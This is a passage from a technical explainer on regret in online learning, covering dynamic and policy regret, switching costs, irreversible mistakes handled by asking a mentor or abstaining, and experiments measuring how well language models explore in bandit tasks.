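Suppose headline 1 always gets a click in the first half of a run and never in the second, while headline 2 does the reverse. Each gets T/2 clicks over the run. A learner that always shows headline 1 has no regret, although switching to headline 2 halfway through would have doubled its clicks.

*Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best action in each round:

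$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^T \Big(\max_a \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t)\Big), \qquad V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a|\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)|.$$

Here $\mu_t(a)$ is the mean reward of action a in round t, and V is the total variation, which measures how much the means change over the whole run. If V grows in proportion to T, linear dynamic regret can be unavoidable.

For slower changes, a simple repair is to restart Exp3 every B rounds. Within each block its regret is of order $\sqrt{AB}$, up to logarithms, so the T/B blocks contribute $T\sqrt{A/B}$. The action that was best at the start of a block may fall behind as the means move, which adds at most 2BV over the run. Balancing the two gives blocks of about $A^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds and dynamic regret of order

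$$(AV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With ten actions, a million rounds and V = 10, the learner restarts about every 4,600 rounds and loses about 0.046 per round, ignoring constants. Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proved in 2014 that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in general. How often to restart depends on V, which a designer rarely knows, but Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo showed in 2021 how to adapt to V during the run.

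### Environments that react

Ordinary regret measures how much more a different action would have earned if the environment had behaved the same way. This is misleading if the environment would have responded to the change in action.

Suppose a player can cooperate or defect in each round, and the opponent copies the player's previous move. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. Always defecting earns the player about 0.2 per round, while always cooperating earns 0.6. But ordinary regret takes the opponent's actual moves as fixed. When the player always defects, those moves are nearly all defections, and cooperating against them would have earned 0, so the player's ordinary regret is zero.

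Low ordinary regret even forces this outcome. Defecting earns at least 0.2 more in the current round whatever the opponent does, so each time the learner cooperates, its regret against always defecting grows by at least 0.2. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore shrink to zero.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* instead. If $x_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the reward in round t after the whole sequence of actions, then

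$$R_{\text{policy}}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T x_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^T x_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

The first term is what the player would have earned by taking the same action from the start, including the environment's responses. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) studies how policy regret relates to ordinary regret. The two conflict in this game. Always defecting has policy regret of about 0.4T, while always cooperating has no policy regret but has ordinary regret of 0.4T.

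No algorithm has sublinear policy regret against every reactive environment. With two actions, the learner takes one of them first with probability at least 1/2, and an environment can assign a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner starts with that action, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected policy regret is then at least about T/2, although its ordinary regret is zero because its later actions don't affect the loss.

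The repair requires the environment to forget. If the reward depends only on the current action and the previous m, the learner can hold each action for a block of τ rounds and give an ordinary bandit algorithm the average reward of the block. Only the first m rounds of a block reflect earlier choices. If the bandit algorithm's regret is R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + Tm/\tau + \tau.$$

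For Exp3, the best τ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In the example above, cooperating for a whole block earns 0.6 in every round except possibly the first, so the learner discovers that cooperating is better.

### The cost of switching

A penalty for switching actions is the simplest reaction of this kind, since it depends only on the current and previous actions. It raises a bandit learner's regret because the learner must switch between actions to compare them. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) shows this with two actions whose losses follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by a small gap ε. A learner that stays on one action sees only the random walk, so it learns nothing about the gap.

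The trade-off is then the same as with expensive labels, with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches in place of the labels, and it again gives $T^{2/3}$.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that when switching actions is penalized, the minimax regret under bandit feedback is of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln A}$ under full feedback. The proof uses a random walk that, unlike an ordinary one, stays between 0 and 1 and still reveals little to a learner that doesn't switch. The paper also shows that an adversary can force any bandit algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ to switch in nearly a constant fraction of the rounds, so adding a penalty for switching to an existing system can make its losses nearly linear.

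A reactive environment can also prevent no-regret learning when the learner has a cooperative partner. In an *assistance game*, a person knows what they want and an assistant must infer it from their actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that if the person has fewer actions than possible preferences, an environment that picks preferences in response to past play can force linear regret. In some games where the person has two actions, the regret is at least T/6. The paper's algorithms therefore assume that the environment doesn't react to past play.

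### Irreversible mistakes

The MDP bounds described earlier assume episodes, so the learner restarts after H steps whatever it has done. For a single unbroken run, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer assumed in 2010 that the learner can get from every state to every other. Their regret bound over T steps, with S states and A actions, is of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms. D is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route. The bound depends on D because a mistake loses at most about as much reward as the learner could have earned during the journey back. If some state can't be reached from another, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

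A two-state example shows that the assumption is necessary. A machine is either working or broken, and it has two buttons. While it works, one button earns 1 and keeps it working, and the other earns 0 and breaks it forever. The learner doesn't know which is which until it presses one, and if it breaks the machine, it can earn nothing afterwards. If the buttons are labelled at random, the first press breaks the machine with probability 1/2, so any learner's expected regret is T/2.

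Some analyses avoid the difficulty by comparing the learner with the best policy from the learner's own current state. A learner that breaks the machine then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from that state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* rejects this measure for high-stakes uses, because driving well after a crash doesn't make up for the crash.

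### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation, as an automated surgeon might ask a supervising doctor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the learner never sees these probabilities. Their product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. The goal is for this total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

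In general, a learner that asks its mentor few questions can't avoid catastrophe as reliably as the mentor. Suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has a small risk of catastrophe, at most 1 in 20,000. The mentor always takes the safe action, but the learner can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another. If it asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

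Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two conditions:

- **Local generalization.** The mentor's action for a similar situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. The difference is at most L times the distance between the situations.
- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the environment can't concentrate its choices on a tiny set of situations.

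The algorithm runs exponential weights over the policies in the class and updates the weights only when it asks the mentor a question. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in any earlier situation close enough to the current one. Exponential weights limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk of each mistake.

The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, shows that it can. Suppose n numbers describe each state, the class has dimension d, and the learner asks about k questions at random times. Ignoring logarithms, exponential weights then proposes a wrong action about dT/k times. If the distance limit is ε, each wrong action adds at most Lε to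 the risk, for a total of

$$L\varepsilon\,\frac{dT}{k} = Ld\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}, \qquad \text{with } k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}, \;\; \varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}.$$

The learner can lose at most about $T$ by leaving the mentor's course, so the regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions is of the same order if the states stay within a bounded region. On the machine with two buttons, the learner has no earlier answers to rely on, so it asks before pressing anything.

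This regret is measured against the mentor, who may not be optimal. It also falls slowly. Ignoring constants, regret per step reaches 0.1 after 10,000 steps when one number describes the state, but only after $10^{22}$ steps when ten do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* acknowledges that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation to run, and it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which no current detector provides.

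### Declining to act

A mentor may not be available, so Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the learner abstain instead. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work for a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

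Trying every action once, as UCB does, can then be disastrous. If extreme inputs are likely enough that the average distance from the typical input is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't always work either. If every input is at distance T, the policy might earn 1 each time or lose about LT at the first attempt. The learner can't find out which without risking the loss, so its regret is linear in at least one of the two cases.

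Their algorithm acts only within distance ln T of the typical input. It divides this region into small cells and keeps acting in a cell until the data show that acting there is harmful. Inside the region it is as optimistic as UCB, because the worst possible loss there grows only logarithmically with T. For inputs with n coordinates drawn from a fixed distribution, its regret is of order

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,P(\text{distance} \ge \ln T),$$

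ignoring L and the noise level. The second term counts the good opportunities that the learner may miss by abstaining. It can be large. If the probability of a distance above r falls like 1/r, the learner abstains in about 7% of a million rounds. The algorithm also has to know L and the noise level in advance, and a designer who underestimates L would let it act where a single mistake is worse than the analysis allows.

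## Whether language models explore well enough to have low regret

UCB has a regret bound because its rule for choosing actions is simple enough to analyse. A language model that chooses actions has no such bound, so researchers have to measure its regret by experiment.

### Playing a bandit in a prompt

In the usual experiment, the prompt describes a bandit, for example as a row of coloured buttons, and lists the actions and rewards so far. The model chooses its next action, a program draws the reward and adds it to the prompt, and this repeats for T rounds. The model's weights don't change, so it can learn only from the text in its context window. The experimenter can calculate the regret because they chose the mean rewards. They also run UCB, posterior sampling and greedy choice on the same problem for comparison.

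In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had language models choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, so a learner that keeps pressing a wrong button has an expected regret of 20 after 100 rounds. Most runs lasted only 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs per prompt, because every round requires a call to the model.

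At this scale, total reward hardly separates good learners from bad ones. UCB's median total was only about 3 higher than greedy's, while luck in the payouts typically changes a single run's total by about 5. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although in half its runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted *suffix failures*, which are runs where the learner never takes the best action after a given round. Greedy choice never took the best action in the second half of the run in 48% of runs, compared with 2% for UCB.

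### What a finite run can show

Sublinear regret describes how regret grows as the number of rounds $T$ goes to infinity, so no finite run can prove or refute it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) knew of no principled test for it, so they proposed two in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. The first checks whether average regret per round falls from one round to the next more often than a fair coin would land heads. The second fits $R(t) = c\,t^{\beta}$ to the observed regret and checks whether $\beta$ is below 1.

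A learner with linear regret can pass both tests. Suppose it accumulates regret of 10 in the first few rounds and then settles on an action that is 0.05 worse than the best. Its regret after $t$ rounds is about $10 + 0.05t$. Its average regret per round keeps falling, and the fitted $\beta$ over 500 rounds is well below 1, but its total regret still grows by 0.05 every round.

Suffix failures are a more direct sign of linear regret. If a learner permanently abandons the best action with probability $p$, and every other action is worse by $\Delta$, its expected regret eventually grows by at least $p\Delta$ per round. With $p = 0.6$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, it grows by at least 0.12 per round. A finite run can't show that the learner would never have returned to the best action, so the evidence is stronger if the failures persist in longer runs.

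### The first results

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts. The only combination that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of each button's count and average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. It had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs of 200 rounds. That rate rose to 12% when a raw list of past rewards replaced the table. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds, so longer runs did not fix the problem. With two other prompts, which asked for a probability for each button, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

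Park and colleagues reported better results, but their main experiments used full feedback, so the model did not need to explore. GPT-4 passed their tests on most loss sequences and in most repeated games, sometimes with lower regret than exponential weights. The margin was smaller in longer runs. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's fitted $\beta$ was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a standard no-regret algorithm. If these exponents held, 100 times as many rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by 50 and the algorithm's by 16.

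GPT-4 also did well on a sequence like the alternating one on which following the leader fails, because it recognized the pattern. But on two less predictable sequences, the tests could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In one, the bad action still alternated but the losses were noisy. In the other, an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model gave more probability, and 0 to the other. The best fixed action then loses at most 5 per round on average, while a model that puts 90% of its probability on one action loses an average of 9.

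### Reading the evidence and gathering it

Some of the early failures came from arithmetic errors. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a raw history of rewards for five actions and asked which action had the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history got longer, which helps explain why the table of averages helped GPT-4.

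That result removes one obstacle, but a greedy learner also picks the action with the highest average. The result doesn't establish whether a model will try an action with a poor average. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) also describes a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills in a game for people and models. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then guesses which one is biased. The best possible strategy guesses correctly 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who finished were right about 61% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did about as well as they did.

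Extended reasoning improved the models' final guesses much more than their choice of buttons. It reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points on average and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at inference, but every model gathered less useful evidence than people did. Pressing a button earns nothing in this game, so the experiment measures how well the models explore, not their cumulative regret.

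### Training models to explore

One remedy is to train a model on a bandit algorithm's decisions, and another is to train it by reinforcement learning on many random bandits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *When Greedy Wins*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on runs of 50 rounds and tested on runs of 300. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on five actions with Gaussian rewards, with 64 runs per row.

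| Learner | Average reward | Rounds with the best action | Runs that never took it after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Posterior sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on UCB's worked calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
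| Qwen, reinforcement learning on each action's regret | 1.01 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning on agreement with UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |

All four kinds of training raised the model's average reward to the level of the standard algorithms. But the trained models also became greedier, and the one that made the best choice most often had the most total failures. Its failure rate of 9.4% exceeds UCB's 4.7% by only three runs out of 64, so this difference alone is weak evidence.

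The model's written reasoning gives a better reason to expect failures. The model trained to agree with UCB usually described the bonus for an action tried n times as $C\sqrt{\ln(n+1)/n}$, whereas UCB's bonus in round t is $C\sqrt{\ln t/n}$. With the teacher's C of 0.5, an action tried once keeps a bonus of 0.42 under the model's formula however many rounds pass, while under UCB its bonus reaches 1.19 by round 300. If the best action's first reward is 1 below the leader's average, UCB will return to it, but a learner that follows the model's formula won't unless the leader's average falls.

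Models can also be trained directly to minimize regret, without labels for the right action. Park and colleagues proposed a *regret loss*, which samples many sequences of losses, calculates the model's regret on each and gives the most weight to those with the highest regret. They proved that minimizing a version of this loss in a very simple one-layer attention model produces a known no-regret algorithm. Small transformers trained with the regret loss had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 did not, although GPT-4 did better in repeated games. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the approach to swap regret.

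In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly train a full language model on its own low-regret runs. This avoids tying the model to one algorithm, but it could favour lucky runs, because a greedy learner that happens to find the best action at once has almost no regret, while proper exploration always adds some.

Purpose-built networks can learn to explore well. In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) trained transformers to find the best action in few tries, and the transformers were competitive with specialized algorithms. However, these transformers are not general language models, and they were tested on the same family of problems they were trained on.

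### How a good average hides total failures

Suppose two actions differ by 0.5 in expected reward and a run lasts 300 rounds. A careful learner has a regret of 20 in every run. A greedier one has a regret of 10 in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it abandons the better action and has a regret of 150. The greedier learner has the lower average regret, at 17, and its median regret is 10.

If the careful learner's regret is logarithmic, it grows to about 36 over 30,000 rounds. The greedier learner's failed runs each have a regret of 15,000, which raises its average regret to more than 750. Training for average reward on short runs therefore favours behaviour that does badly over long runs.

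Failures can be even harder to see in averages when the second-best action is often nearly as good as the best. In the table above, greedy choice earned 97% as much as UCB even though it failed in a quarter of its runs. A useful report of a model's regret would include the share of failed runs and how that share changes with the horizon.

### Action names that mislead

Action names affect a language model's choices but not UCB's. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three actions with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The version discussed below had no noise, so trying each action once was enough to find the best. They named the actions with random strings, with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or with descriptions from which a model could infer each action's value using general knowledge. They then swapped the names of the best and worst actions.

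The table gives regret in the clothing-recommendation scenario as a fraction of the maximum possible, where 1 means taking the worst action in every round.

| Learner | Random strings | Ranking words, correct | Ranking words, swapped | General knowledge, correct | General knowledge, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
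| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The names act like a prior. An accurate prior reduces the exploration needed, which is why the models could beat UCB when the names were accurate, but a strong wrong prior can keep a learner from ever testing the alternatives. The swapped ranking words affected Gemini much less than the other two models, but it was still vulnerable to misleading descriptions.

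The models also explored more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the gaps between the actions were the same. A warning in the prompt that names might be misleading usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it otherwise. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the differences between correct and swapped names are mostly very large.

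These results also affect how to interpret other benchmarks, because a model can score well without learning from rewards if the action names are sensible.

### When a language model beats a standard algorithm

Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, compared methods built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with standard bandit algorithms on simulated film recommendation. Their own method has a language model predict each action's reward several times, then uses the average plus the spread of these predictions in place of an upper confidence bound. When the reward depended on features of the text, the best version of this method had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. LinUCB had the lowest regret when the reward was linear in numerical features.

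Even when a problem involves text, the language model may not need to make the decisions. An *embedding* turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Berdica and colleagues found that standard bandit algorithms using embeddings matched or exceeded the accuracy of language-model methods at a fraction of the cost. They also propose a test for choosing between the two approaches, based on how the actions' embeddings are arranged.

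Harris and Slivkins similarly found that linear regression used the data better than language models on tasks with contexts. It chose the best action more often than any language model they tested, including GPT-5.2, even when the rewards weren't linear. Giving GPT-4 a code interpreter helped on the linear task, but one such experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours.

Language models were more useful for narrowing down a huge set of actions. When the task was to find a suitable title for a paper's abstract, for example, a model suggested a short list and an ordinary bandit algorithm chose from it. If the list has k candidates and the best of them falls short of the best possible action by $\varepsilon$, the regret is of order

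$$\varepsilon T + \sqrt{kT}.$$

The second term no longer depends on the number of possible titles. The first term is linear, so a fixed list gives low regret only if the model's suggestions include a nearly optimal title.

### Results on newer models

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from other kinds of task. *CrashGym* (2026) tests decisions about simulated market crashes, and measures the regret of a single final decision. When the models could run experiments first, mean regret fell from 10.0 to 1.6 for GPT-5.5, from 6.1 to 0.8 for a deployment called Sol, and from 19.9 to 3.6 for one called Terra. For a fourth, Luna, the improvement was too small to be clear. None of the four did clearly better when choosing its own experiments than when given a fixed mix. The models made good use of evidence, but the study doesn't show that they were good at deciding what evidence to collect.

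*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) studies models that have to learn which of their peers to consult. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, an explicit exploration method had about the same regret as leaving the choice to the models. The paper suggests this is because most of the peers were similarly capable, so choosing the wrong one added little regret. Final accuracy was still higher with the explicit method (77% compared with 72%).

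Agents can also explore too little in longer tasks that aren't set up as bandit problems. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by frontier agents to improve another language model through further training. The agents changed their overall strategy in only 2.1% of the transitions from one training run to the next. Giving an agent a single instruction partway through improved the result by up to 17.44 points compared with letting it continue without one on the same budget. The agents could carry out better strategies but rarely tried them unprompted.

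### An exploration algorithm around the model, or a better model

When there are only a few actions with numerical rewards, there is a strong case for using an explicit algorithm. UCB takes almost no compute and has a guarantee, and the best trained language models only roughly match it. A language model is more useful when there are too many actions to try and their descriptions are informative. HELiX and the short-list method both use a language model for this part of the problem and an explicit rule for exploration. *DORA Explorer* (2026) also adds exploration to a language model without retraining it.

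The opposing view is that better models will make such rules unnecessary. In support of this view, GPT-5-mini reads a history of rewards much better than GPT-4 does, and Gemini equalled UCB in the test with random names. The trained Qwen models may also be greedy because of flaws in their training, which longer runs or a loss that emphasizes the worst cases could reduce. In theory, exploration is much easier when a pretrained model already gives good answers often enough.

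But prior knowledge can't replace exploration entirely, because a learner can discover that its prior is wrong only by testing it. When the ranking words were swapped, OLMo kept choosing the action called "Highest" and receiving about 25. Those rewards gave no sign that another action gave 75, which OLMo would have found by trying each of the other two actions once.
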